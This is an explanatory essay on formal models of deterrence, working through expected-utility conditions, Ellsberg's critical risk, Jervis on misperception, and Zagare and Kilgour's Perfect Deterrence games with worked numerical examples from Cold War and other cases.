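# How an adversary's beliefs about punishment enter formal models of deterrence

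## What must a state believe for a threat of punishment to deter it?

Deterrence is one state's attempt to keep another from acting by convincing it that it would be worse off if it did. States have long threatened each other this way, but most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists were trying to work out what nuclear weapons could prevent. Much of that theory consists of small mathematical models, which represent the attacker's beliefs as the probability of punishment and the harm it would do.

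In these models, one state, the *challenger*, may attack or otherwise upset the status quo, and another, the *defender*, threatens to punish it. The defender can discourage an attack in two broad ways. *Deterrence by denial* makes success look unlikely, for instance by fortifying the border. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens to harm the challenger afterwards, for instance by bombing its factories, even if the attack succeeds.

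A threat of punishment works only through what the challenger believes. A defender that has powerful weapons and intends to use them can fail to deter if the challenger thinks it is bluffing, and a bluff can succeed if the challenger believes it. The defender's *capability* is its means of inflicting harm. Its *resolve* is its actual willingness to bear costs in order to punish, which the challenger cannot observe directly. *Credibility* is the degree to which the challenger believes that the defender would carry out the threat. Charles Glaser (2011) points out in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security* that during the Cold War nobody doubted that the United States could devastate the Soviet Union. American leaders worried about whether Moscow believed they would do it for the sake of an ally, when Soviet missiles could devastate the United States in return.

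Theorists usually express credibility as a probability, but they do not all define it the same way. Glaser defines it as the probability the challenger assigns to the defender carrying out its threat. The review article *Deterrence theory* (2010) defines it as the opponent's estimate of the probability that a state prefers fighting to backing down. The two definitions give the same number if a defender that prefers to fight always fights and one that prefers to back down always backs down. They can differ if a war can also start by accident, or if a defender can bind itself in advance to do something it would rather not do.

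Either way, the number is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly a particular person believes something, whether or not any record of past cases supports the belief. There was no record of how often the United States had defended West Berlin against a Soviet invasion, but a Soviet leader could still have thought such a defense about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. His subjective probability would then have been 0.3.

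The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to the person choosing, each multiplied by its probability. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Gary Schaub, 2009) applies this rule to deterrence. The challenger compares the expected utility of complying with that of defying, and the threat works if it makes defying worth less than complying.

### The basic condition

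Let *p* be the challenger's perceived probability that the defender will punish an attack. Let *B* be what an unpunished attack is worth to the challenger, and *C* the loss it expects if the defender does punish it. Give the status quo a value of 0. An attack then brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and −*C* with probability *p*, and the challenger holds back when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC* < 0.

Suppose the challenger wants to seize a border province. Seizing it would be worth *B* = 10 if the defender did not punish the attack, but punishment would leave the challenger *C* = 40 worse off than if it had not attacked. If the challenger believes the probability of punishment is *p*, it values the attack at 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*. A challenger that puts *p* at 0.1 values the attack at 5 and attacks, while one that puts *p* at 0.3 values it at −5 and does not. The value changes sign at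 *p* = 0.2, a threshold known as the critical risk.

The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of *C* to *B* affects the challenger's choice. *C* is the net loss from punishment. If the challenger would keep the province even after the defender's reprisal, the reprisal must do 50 units of damage to produce a net loss of 40, since the province offsets 10. Using the damage alone as *C* would overstate the threat's deterrent effect.

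Alexander George and Richard Smoke gave nearly the same condition in 1974. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, their challenger holds back if *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *R* is the further damage it risks. This rearranges to the inequality above, with *C* + *R* in place of *C*. George and Smoke were considering extended deterrence, in which the defender protects a third country, so their *p* was the chance that the United States would come to that country's aid at all.

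Denial works in the same sum by lowering the expected gain from an attack. Suppose a challenger has *p* = 0.15, so that attacking is worth 2.5, and new fortifications persuade it that the attack would succeed only half the time. If failure alone does it no harm, its expected gain when unpunished falls from 10 to 5. The attack is now worth 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 40 = −1.75, and the challenger holds back although its beliefs about punishment have not changed. Without any threat of punishment, however, an attack that costs nothing to try keeps a positive value however poor its chances. Glaser makes this objection to relying on denial alone, and thinks it especially serious for cyber attacks, which cost the attacker almost nothing.

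A defender also cannot raise *C* and assume that *p* will stay the same. Yamashita, following the strategist Glenn Snyder's work of 1959, notes that threats of punishment generally involve more damage than threats of denial but are less likely to be carried out. The defender will hesitate to do something so destructive, especially if the other side can retaliate in kind, and the challenger knows this. Suppose the defender in the example makes a far more terrible threat, raising *C* from 40 to 90, but the challenger finds it hard to believe and lowers *p* from 0.3 to 0.05. The value of attacking rises from −5 to 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so the bigger threat gives the challenger a reason to attack.

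These models assume that the challenger is rational, but only in a thin sense. *Deterrence theory* distinguishes procedural rationality, which means gathering information and weighing options in an orderly way, from instrumental rationality, which means only choosing the option one prefers given the situation as one sees it. The models assume the second kind, which even a leader in a rage, or one with absurd beliefs about his enemy, can satisfy. The objection that leaders are often emotional or ill-informed therefore doesn't defeat the models, but almost any attack becomes rational if the analyst may choose the attacker's preferences afterwards. To avoid this, Schaub assumes that an actor's preferences stay fairly stable, so that evidence from one decision constrains the explanation of the next. The same applies to *p* and *C*. An analyst who infers from an attack that *p* must have been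 low has not explained the attack unless other evidence also shows that *p* was low.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

The *p* in the condition is the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender will punish. Even if that estimate is far off, it is the right number for predicting what the challenger will do.

The defender does not know *p* and must estimate it. Schaub describes two ways that guesses about an adversary's mind can go wrong. A defender that sees no danger may fail to make a threat, as he thinks the United States did before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. One that wrongly sees danger may provoke a crisis. Schaub's example is Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba to stop an American invasion he believed was coming. The American think tank NIPP (2025) accordingly argues for "tailoring" deterrence to each opponent, which means learning how that opponent perceives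 risk and what costs and benefits it expects.

A third number is outside analysts' estimate of how likely deterrence is to fail. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at about 1 percent a year. He counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence from 1955 without a nuclear war, and looks for further evidence in near misses, much as an engineer learns from tire bursts that did not cause a crash. At that rate, a child with a life expectancy of 85 years has a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime.

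Hellman's figure is the probability of war over a period of time, while *p* is how likely the challenger thinks punishment is. His figure also includes wars that could start without any leader comparing an attack with the status quo. One of his cases is the Soviet submarine captain who, by one account, ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 before another officer talked him out of it. The two numbers tend to move in opposite directions, because deterrence is less likely to fail when the challenger is more certain of punishment. Hellman also cites President Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of war in that crisis had been between one in three and even, which was likewise a probability of war and not an estimate of what Khrushchev believed.

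In the province example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the challenger's *p* is 0.3 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.1. The defender's average estimate of *p* is then 0.28. At that value the attack is worth −4 to the challenger, so deterrence looks secure. But the challenger attacks if *p* is 0.1, so the defender should expect an attack with probability 0.1. The average is correct, but relying on it alone hides this risk.

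### Misjudging the cost and misjudging the credibility

Robert Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) is the classic account of how beliefs about punishment go wrong. Jervis defines expected punishment by its perceived cost and perceived probability, and argues that deterrence can fail if the two sides hold different beliefs about either.

A threatener and its target can disagree so much about how harmful a punishment would be that the target sees it as a reward. Theodore Roosevelt warned during a civil conflict in Cuba that he would send in troops if the fighting damaged American property. Both Cuban factions thought American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. In the notation above, *C* was negative, so making the threat more credible made an attack more attractive.

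More often, the punishment would hurt, but the defender underestimates how much the challenger values what it could gain by attacking. Jervis argues that through the 1960s American officials worried about making their threats against North Vietnam believable, when the real problem was that the North would rather fight the threatened war than give up reunification. Suppose that *B* is 100 instead of 10, with *C* still 40. A challenger that puts the probability of punishment at *p* = 0.6 values the attack at 40 − 24 = 16 and goes ahead. A defender that still believed *B* to be 10 would calculate the attack's value to the challenger as −20 and expect the threat to deter it.

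A threat can also deter more strongly when a state overestimates the damage it would suffer. In the 1930s British planners feared that Germany would open a war by destroying London. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, mostly because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War, and they believed Hitler had a bombing force that he had not built. Jervis calls this self-deterrence. He doubts that the mistake was innocent, because the high estimates suited the air force, the supporters of appeasement and their opponents, for different reasons.

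Jervis thinks that misperceptions of credibility are probably the more important cause of deterrence failure, though he concedes that firm conclusions are hard to draw and that scholars know remarkably little about how leaders judge credibility. His caution is warranted, because the two kinds of error are harder to separate than they seem, as his own best example shows.

### Japan in 1941

Jervis writes that Japan's leaders had no doubt the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them doubted that it would fight to the end. They thought the stakes were too low for an all-out American effort, and that the United States, unable to win a limited war, would accept a settlement leaving Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler made a similar calculation in September 1939. He expected Britain and France to declare war over Poland but doubted that they would keep fighting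 once Poland had fallen.

So Japan's *p* was high, but its *C* was too low to deter it. A challenger certain of punishment (*p* = 1) values an attack at −*C*, so if peace is worth 0 to it, any positive *C* is enough to deter it. Japan attacked, so under these assumptions its leaders must have expected to come out ahead even after the Americans fought back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that East Asia was worth 10 to them and the short war they expected would cost 6. A punished attack then yields 4, so *C* is −4.

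Jervis classifies the case as misperceived value, but it could equally be classified as misperceived credibility, depending on how the punishment is defined. If the punishment is war of any kind, Japan thought it nearly certain but mild. Japan also thought that the war the United States actually fought, which ended in Japan's surrender, would be ruinous but was very unlikely. If that long war has a value of −40 and a probability of 0.05, and the short war keeps its value of 4 with a probability of 0.95, the attack is worth 3.8 − 2 = 1.8. Under either classification, a defender has to specify the punishment before asking how likely the adversary thinks it is. Jervis argues that Washington needed to persuade Japan that the United States would keep fighting after early defeats, but its leaders did not try because they thought this was obvious.

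Deterrence can also fail when a state expects peace to be bad for it. Jervis argues that in the autumn of 1941 Japan expected the position it had built to erode drastically if it did not go to war, and that China had similar expectations before it entered the Korean War in 1950. In a compatible account, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Jeffrey Record (2009) calls the failure of deterrence mutual. He argues that the United States overestimated economic sanctions as a deterrent and underestimated the part that fear and honor played in Japanese thinking, while Japan underestimated the resolve of an aroused American society.

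If the challenger in the province example expects to lose 15 by doing nothing, it attacks when *p* = 0.3, because the attack is still worth −5, which is better than −15. The model can still set the status quo at 0, as long as *B* and *C* are both measured from the future the challenger expects if it holds back. Measured that way, an unpunished attack is worth 25 and a punished one −25, so the challenger is deterred only if it thinks punishment is more likely than not.

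A defender can easily make this mistake because it naturally measures outcomes from the present, which it finds tolerable. It may then estimate *p*, the prize and the damage correctly and still be taken by surprise. It may also overlook one remedy, making restraint less painful for the adversary. According to Jervis, American leaders did not consider in either 1941 or 1950 that even a well-made deterrent might fail, so they never weighed the harm of a war against the harm of concessions.

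## How likely must punishment seem before an attack stops paying?

In the province example, the challenger stops wanting to attack once it puts the probability of punishment above 0.2. To find this threshold, the critical risk *p*\*, for any stake and cost, rewrite the value of an attack, (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*, as *B* − *p*(*B* + *C*). This equals 0, the value of the status quo, when

*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *C*).

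*B* + *C* is the difference between the best and worst payoffs from attacking, and *B* is the part of that difference that lies above the status quo. If not attacking is worth *S* rather than 0, the threshold becomes (*B* − *S*) / (*B* + *C*).

| Change to the example | Unpunished attack | Holding back | Punished attack | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | −40 | 0.2 |
| Prize twice as valuable | 20 | 0 | −40 | 0.33 |
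| Harsher punishment | 10 | 0 | −90 | 0.1 |
| Worse future without an attack | 10 | −15 | −40 | 0.5 |
| Better future without an attack | 10 | 5 | −40 | 0.1 |

Harsher threats bring diminishing returns. Raising the punishment from 40 to 90 units halves the critical risk, but halving it again requires raising the punishment to 190. Making peace 5 units better lowers the critical risk as much as the first 50-unit increase in punishment does. This gives some support to the remedy that Jervis thought American leaders had overlooked.

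The table also understates the effect of a bigger prize if the challenger would keep the province after a reprisal. A province worth 20 would then offset more of the damage, so the net loss would fall from 40 to 30 and the critical risk would rise to 0.4.

A defender can also use the formula to find how severe a punishment must be when the challenger doubts it will happen. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, considers a challenger that would gain 20 from an unpunished attack and thinks retaliation is only 10 percent likely. Retaliation must then inflict a loss of at least 180 to deter the attack. If the challenger thought retaliation was 1 percent likely, the loss would have to be at least 1,980.

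### The risk of resisting a threat

The term "critical risk" comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who used it in a series of lectures in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the published version of one of those lectures, treats both blackmail and deterrence as the art of influencing someone's choice by threatening them. The victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish the victim or not.

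Ellsberg opened with the case of a New York bank teller. A "little old lady" handed him a note threatening to throw a glass of acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money, and he gave her $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman uses illustrative numbers for the teller's losses. The teller loses nothing if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. If he believes she will carry it out with probability *p*, resisting has an expected loss of 100*p*, which is worse than complying when *p* is above 1/5.

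The teller is the challenger. Resisting corresponds to attacking and complying to holding back, so *B* is the 20 he saves by resisting successfully, and *C* is the 80 he loses, beyond what he would lose by complying, if the robber punishes him. The threshold depends on how much the robber asks for as well as on how much harm the acid would do. If complying meant losing 50, he would resist unless he thought she was at least 50% likely to punish him.

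Ellsberg returned to the idea in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. He had taken part in the Cuban missile crisis and in the decisions of 1964 and 1965 to bomb North Vietnam, and he wanted to explain why pressure had worked against the Soviet Union but failed against North Vietnam. He wrote that the United States had to make the adversary perceive a risk greater than the adversary's critical risk. The Soviet Union could take its missiles out of Cuba without endangering its government, so its critical risk was fairly low. Wide support from Congress, allies and the public during the crisis made President Kennedy's final ultimatum highly believable.

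North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher, because its leaders regarded the struggle in the South as vital. Their perceived risk was much lower, because they could see that President Johnson was campaigning in 1964 against a wider war, and they doubted that the United States could keep up extreme attacks or endure a long conflict. Ellsberg thought that American officials had little power to change either the critical risk or the perceived risk.

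Before the bombing began, American intelligence analysts saw little chance that limited attacks would sway Hanoi. Their judgment gives Ellsberg's account some support beyond hindsight, which matters because anyone explaining an outcome afterward can always choose a critical risk that fits it.

### The risk of waiting

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg used "critical risk" for a different danger, that of an American first strike. Soviet leaders can either launch an all-out nuclear attack on the United States (Strike) or do anything else (Wait). If they wait, the United States may strike them first. The critical risk is the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking.

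Let *q* be the probability that Soviet leaders give to an American first strike. They value peace at *v*₁₁, striking first at *v*₂₁ and suffering an American first strike at *v*₁₂. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*v*₁₁ + *qv*₁₂, and striking is worth *v*₂₁. The two are equal when

*q*\* = (*v*₁₁ − *v*₂₁) / (*v*₁₁ − *v*₁₂).

Suppose Soviet leaders value peace at 0, striking first at −70 and being struck first at −100. If they think an American attack has probability *q*, waiting is worth −100*q* to them, and the critical risk above which they strike first is 70/100 = 0.7. If they think an attack is 50 percent likely, they value waiting at −50 and wait. If they think it is 80 percent likely, they value waiting at −80 and strike, although they expect war to be terrible for them whether or not they strike first.

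A blackmailer wants its victim to think the threatened harm is likely, whereas a state that fears a surprise attack wants its adversary to think that it will not strike first itself. So a threat of punishment fails when the perceived risk of punishment is below the critical risk, while fear of a first strike leads to war when the perceived risk of that strike is above the critical risk.

The 1960 model includes the probability of punishment in *v*₂₁ rather than stating it separately. Suppose Soviet leaders value a first strike at −90 if enough American missiles survive to retaliate and at −10 if too few do. If they think retaliation is 75 percent likely, striking is worth −67.5 − 2.5 = −70, as above. If American missiles become easier to destroy and Soviet leaders think retaliation is only 50 percent likely, striking is worth −50. The critical risk then falls to 0.5, so a weaker suspicion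 of the Americans would be enough to make them strike.

Vick adapted Ellsberg's model and concluded that a state must not seem to its adversary to be either a "wimp" or a "bully". A wimp invites attack because the adversary expects no retaliation, and a bully does because the adversary expects to be attacked anyway. Vick also added the case in which both sides strike at once, which Ellsberg's formula leaves out. If Soviet leaders value that outcome at −80, the threshold in the example rises from 0.7 to 70/90, or about 0.78, because a strike no longer guarantees the advantage of going first.

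### How more missiles can make an attack more tempting

Ellsberg applied the model to American plans to put intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would sit above ground at fixed sites and take a long time to launch. The usual argument for them was that any addition to the American arsenal would increase the punishment for a Soviet attack. Ellsberg replied that they would add little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy them without warning using its many medium-range missiles and bombers. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging to the Soviet Union and more attractive to the United States.

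In the example, suppose the missiles lower the value to the Soviet Union of striking first only from −70 to −72, but lower the value of being struck first from −100 to −140. The critical risk falls from 0.7 to 72/140, or about 0.51. Soviet leaders may also raise *q*, because they can see that the United States now has more to gain from attacking. If *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.55, waiting is worth −77 and striking −72, so the missiles provoke the attack they were supposed to deter. American leaders may anticipate this and become more inclined to strike first themselves, which gives the Soviet Union still more to fear. Thomas Schelling, another strategist of the period, called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

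Ellsberg had made much the same argument in his 1959 lecture. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*, he said that Russia might not hesitate to attack if Khrushchev became convinced that there was some probability of an American first strike. But he deduced the danger from the payoffs, and the 1960 paper offers no evidence about how Soviet leaders saw the missiles.

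His remedy was to buy weapons that could survive an attack but would add little to a first strike, such as missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles on land. These weapons lower *v*₂₁, the value of a Soviet first strike. If it falls from −70 to −95 in the original example, the critical risk rises to 0.95. If it falls to −100, Soviet leaders have no reason to strike even when they are certain that the Americans will.

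### How much room there is for error

Two adversaries may both be deterred even though one is far closer to attacking. Ellsberg therefore proposed a second index of the reliability of deterrence, the value of waiting minus the value of striking. This margin equals (*v*₁₁ − *v*₁₂)(*q*\* − *q*), so it depends on the stakes as well as on the gap between the perceived and critical risks. With the original payoffs and *q* = 0.3, the margin is 100 × 0.4 = 40.

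A wide margin protects against errors in American estimates of Soviet values, and against changes in those values after a defeat in a limited war or an uprising at home. In the example, the value of peace would have to fall by about 57 units before Soviet leaders preferred to strike. Ellsberg also expected that leaders who strongly preferred waiting would take more care to prevent false alarms and unauthorized launches.

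A change can raise the margin while lowering the critical risk. Suppose a new weapon lowers the value to the Soviet Union of striking first from −70 to −90 and of being struck first from −100 to −140, while *q* stays at 0.3. The margin grows from 40 to 48, but the critical risk falls from 0.7 to about 0.64. Soviet leaders now prefer waiting by a wider margin, yet a smaller rise in their fear of an American strike would lead them to attack.

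Hunter (1972), in *Some Aspects of a Decision-Making Model in Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, worked out conditions under which a change improves one index without worsening the other, and found that checking them takes more information than a policymaker is ever likely to have. When he tried realistic ranges for the payoffs and for *q*, the two indices sometimes rose and sometimes fell. He concluded that the model does not predict whether realistic changes in forces strengthen deterrence. Ellsberg's argument about the European missiles withstands this criticism better than most, because he expected the missiles to have almost no effect on the one payoff that would have favored them. But he drew that expectation from military analysis, and the formula could not have supplied it.

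### Tiny probabilities and enormous costs

Nuclear weapons push the critical risk of punishment close to zero. If the province is still worth 10 but retaliation would inflict a loss of 10,000 on the challenger, *p*\* is 10/10,010, or about one in a thousand. With a loss of a million, it is about one in 100,000. Vick considers the limit in which the loss grows without bound. Any probability of retaliation above zero is then enough to deter, so the defender hardly needs to show that it is committed to retaliating, and a small nuclear force with little flexibility would be enough.

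Zagare and Kilgour (2000) write in *Perfect Deterrence* that most theorists who explained the Cold War peace by the distribution of power thought parity and the enormous costs of nuclear war made a deliberate war virtually impossible. Zagare and Kilgour see no more reason to believe this than there was to believe Norman Angell, who argued just before the First World War that war had become too costly. The comparison shows that states may fight a war whose costs an analyst considers prohibitive, but not whether their leaders disbelieved the costs or accepted them.

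Vick's own objection uses the example of an airline passenger. If she values her own death at minus infinity, any chance of a crash gives flying an expected value of minus infinity. Staying at home has the same expected value, because she could die there too, so she cannot use the calculation to choose between them. Since people do fly, Vick concludes that they treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. He cites experimental psychologists who found that most people do this when an outcome is extremely bad and its probability is near zero.

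A simpler explanation for the passenger's behavior is that she does not regard death as infinitely bad. If a trip is worth 1 to her and death is worth minus a million, she should fly whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in a million. Her choice fits the formula without rounding, so the case for rounding depends on the experiments.

If challengers do round small probabilities down to zero, a threat that should deter them may fail. Suppose a challenger would gain 10 from an unpunished attack but lose 10,000 if the defender retaliated, and thinks retaliation 0.5 percent likely. The expected value of attacking is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 10,000, or about −40, so it should hold back. If it treats any probability below 1 percent as zero, it values the attack at 10 and goes ahead. Vick infers that a defender must keep the perceived probability of retaliation well above a threshold whose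 position it does not know. He thinks this favors having a range of possible responses, so that an attacker cannot find a plan that seems unlikely to bring retaliation.

Challengers may also doubt how much damage retaliation would do. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), which Ellsberg said he was partly trying to formalize, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence is "not automatic". Deterring a surprise attack depends on the damage that the surviving weapons could do. Ellsberg cites Wohlstetter's point that a Soviet attack without warning might leave the United States able to inflict less destruction than Russia had already suffered in its history. The huge *C* in the formula assumes retaliation by the whole arsenal, so an attacker that expects to destroy most of the arsenal will use a much smaller value.

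Even a challenger that believes in the full cost of punishment may attack if holding back seems just as bad. In *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (1999), Ellsberg describes a kind of advice he kept finding in documents on American decisions about Vietnam in 1961. Advisers recommended a course of action as the only one with any chance of winning, without estimating that chance or how bad failure would be. Ellsberg writes that leaders often accepted such advice as if every outcome were either victory, worth 1, or defeat, worth 0. A leader who thinks this way treats humiliation at home and national ruin as equally bad. Holding back is then worth −*C*, the same as being punished, so the critical risk is (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *C*) = 1. No threat of uncertain punishment can deter him, however severe the punishment.

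Ellsberg limits this to cases in which the humiliation is nearly certain and close at hand, while the catastrophe is only possible and usually further off. But he also states, as an empirical rule, that leaders will endanger any number of people to avoid an otherwise certain loss of power. That rule is too strong, since Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba in 1962 even though, as Ellsberg notes in his 1970 paper, the retreat may have contributed to his downfall.

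### What Ellsberg thought the model was for

Ellsberg wrote in 1960 that his framework could not capture all the complexities of strategic choices and was at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and testing proposed answers. An analyst who asks only whether new missiles would increase the damage the Soviets would suffer if they attacked is in effect using a model with one variable. With Ellsberg's framework, he must also consider the others. Ellsberg complained that policymakers rejected abstract models as too simple and then relied on cruder ones they had never written down.

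Vick worried that the numbers would mislead people anyway. He wrote that theorists choose them arbitrarily and that readers tend to forget this. By 1970 Ellsberg also questioned whose values and beliefs the models were supposed to represent. In his view, analysts presented conflicts as duels between the president and a single foe, which left out the divisions within governments and societies that had done most to weaken American threats against North Vietnam.

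The 1960 model also takes *q* as given. Ellsberg recognized that Soviet leaders would base it partly on what they thought the United States would gain by attacking, but he chose not to define a game in which each side reasons about the other. Powell later put critical risk into such a game in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, with players who are unsure of each other's resolve. In his later work on ambiguity, Ellsberg questioned whether people always have definite probabilities to put into the formula.

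## How do models represent doubt about whether the defender would really punish?

The critical risk shows how high *p* must be to deter an attack, but not what determines *p*. We can derive *p* from a game that includes the defender's choice, because a rational challenger will consider what the defender would want to do after an attack.

In the province example, the defender might value the status quo at 0, giving up the province at −10 and a war over it at −50. Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. The defender decides last and loses less by conceding than by fighting. The challenger can work this out, so it sets *p* at 0 and attacks. If the defender instead valued a war at −5, it would rather fight, so the challenger would set *p* at 1 and hold back.

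If the challenger knows the defender's preferences, *p* can only be 0 or 1, so the model cannot represent a threat that the challenger half believes. In *Game Theory, Diplomatic History and Security Studies*, Zagare applies this to Cold War strategy and concludes that if both sides are rational and war is the worst outcome for both, the defender will always concede and the status quo cannot last. Many theorists made both assumptions and still concluded that nuclear deterrence was very stable. In *Double deterrence* (2023), Zagare objects that they treated states as rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others.

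Thomas Schelling developed one solution to the credibility problem, in which the defender threatens a risk of war instead of war itself. Another solution is to assume that the challenger does not know the defender's preferences.

### Hard and soft defenders

A challenger that does not know whether a war would lower the defender's payoff by 5 or by 50 does not know which of two games it is playing. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi proposed modeling this uncertainty as a random draw. Before the game starts, a fictitious player called Nature picks the defender's *type* (in this example, a defender that would lose 5 or one that would lose 50), with probabilities that both sides know. The defender sees the result, but the challenger does not.

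In the simplest case, the defender is either *hard*, meaning it prefers fighting to conceding, or *soft*, meaning it prefers conceding. The defender knows which type it is, but the challenger doesn't. The probability that the challenger assigns to each type before the crisis is its *prior*. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, suggests that a prior might come from intelligence analysis, the other state's conduct in earlier crises or its dealings with third countries.

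A model can include more than two types of defender. Zagare (2023) gives a defender facing two challengers four possible types. A "semi-submissive" defender would give way to the first challenger but fight the second. A "semi-staunch" defender would fight the first, but would not fight the second if it had already given way to the first. The defender can therefore have a different *p* for each challenger.

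### The one-sided game

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour built their Perfect Deterrence Theory on games of this kind. The name refers to the economist Reinhard Selten's requirement of "perfectness", which is that players choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. Under this requirement, a player cannot deter by threatening something it would not want to do.

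In their simplest game, doubt is one-sided because the defender may be hard or soft but the challenger has only one type. Suppose that the challenger in the province example has a prior probability of 0.1 that the defender is hard.

1. Nature makes the defender hard with probability 0.1 and soft with probability 0.9.
2. The challenger, without knowing which, attacks or holds back.
3. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or concedes.

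If we work backwards, a hard defender fights because −5 is better than −10, and a soft one concedes because −10 is better than −50. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Rudimentary Asymmetric Deterrence Game*, note that this holds in every equilibrium. The probability of punishment therefore equals the probability that the defender is hard.

With a prior of 0.1, the attack has an expected value of 5, the same as when *p* was given, so the challenger attacks. It would hold back if its prior were above the critical risk, *B*/(*B* + *C*) = 0.2. Ellsberg's formula still holds, but *p* now comes from the challenger's prior.

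Each side of the threshold has one equilibrium. Zagare calls them the Deterrence Equilibrium, in which the challenger always holds back, and the Attack Equilibrium, in which it always attacks. In the example, the challenger gets the province nine times out of ten. One time in ten, it meets a hard defender and the two fight a war, although both prefer the status quo to war and both know this.

The game also explains why *p* tends to fall as threats grow. Suppose the challenger thinks a war could cost the defender anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, while conceding would cost it 10. The defender fights only if war would cost it less than 10, so *p* is 0.1. If the defender plans a larger war that doubles its own possible costs and raises *C* from 40 to 90, *p* falls to 0.05. The attack is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, the same as before.

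Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, therefore favors "minimum deterrence", a threat severe enough to deter but not so severe that nobody believes it. A greater stake makes the threat more believable. If the province is worth 30 to the defender instead of 10, the challenger's *p* rises to 0.3 and it holds back, even though the defender has bought no new weapons.

Zagare and Kilgour call a threat "capable" if carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than the status quo, which in this notation means that *C* is positive. This is narrower than having the means to do harm. A threat that is not capable cannot deter, even if it is credible. The United States had ample means in 1941, but if Japan's leaders expected to gain even from a war, the American threat was not capable in this sense.

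### When each side doubts the other

In the one-sided game, the defender moves last. Often, though, the challenger must choose between war and backing down after the defender resists. Zagare shows that even a soft defender can deter in this case. If the challenger would back down when resisted, the defender can safely resist, and a challenger that foresees this does not challenge the status quo.

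The defender's willingness to resist now depends on its own doubts about the challenger. In Slantchev's version of the game, a soft defender gets 10 if the challenger backs down, −10 if it concedes and −15 if there is a war, so it would rather concede than fight. Suppose it gives probability *x* to the challenger being hard, meaning willing to go to war when resisted. Resisting is then worth 10(1 − *x*) − 15*x*, or 10 − 25*x*, which is better than conceding whenever *x* is below 0.8. A soft defender will therefore resist unless it is at least 80 percent sure that the challenger is hard, and the challenger's *p* has to include a guess about *x*.

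Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Generalized Mutual Deterrence Game*, model two states that each want something from the other, so each is both challenger and defender. Each may be hard or soft. Both decide at the same time whether to attack, and if only one attacks, the other then fights back or concedes. Kim (2020), in *Implications of Perfect Deterrence Theory for South Korea*, names the equilibria of this game and explains what these would mean for the two Koreas.

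In a numerical example, each state values the status quo at 0, seizing the other's province at 10 and losing its own at −20. War is worth −10 to a hard state and −40 to a soft one. Both states assign the same probability to their opponent being hard.

| Probability that the other is hard | Equilibrium | Who attacks | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Sure-Thing Deterrence | Neither state | 0 |
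| 0.6 | Hybrid | Hard states, a third of the time | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | Separating | Hard states, always | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | Attack | One state, always | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | Bluff | Hard states always, soft states about a quarter of the time | 0.11 |

Sure-Thing Deterrence requires that even a hard state prefer not to attack, because a defender that does not know which type it faces has to deter the harder one. A hard state that attacks gets 10 against a soft rival and −10 against a hard one, so it holds back only if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to be hard. A soft state has more to fear from war and would hold back if it thought that likelihood was only 20 percent.

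Kim applies this to North Korea. He thinks the surest course for Seoul is to make war look worse to a hard regime in Pyongyang, for example by displaying new strike aircraft. He also approves of rules that let front-line commanders order retaliation quickly, because such rules make a response more believable. He is wary of using money to improve the status quo for the North, because the leadership can divert the money to its weapons programs.

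In the Bluff equilibrium, soft states sometimes attack, hoping the other will give way. If each state has a prior probability of 0.1 of being hard, the chance that both are hard is only 1 percent, yet war breaks out 11 percent of the time. In about half of these wars, both states would have preferred to concede. Kim warns of this danger for two Koreas that both lack credibility.

### Why the same beliefs can lead to peace or war

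The probability that a rival is hard does not always determine the probability that it will fight. Three of the equilibria in the table share a prior of 0.6 but differ in what each state expects the other to do. If a hard state expects hard rivals to attack, it will have a war with a hard rival whether or not it attacks first. Holding back would only lose it the chance to take a soft rival's province, so it attacks, and its rivals are right to expect this. If it expects every rival to hold back, it can have peace with all of them by holding back too.

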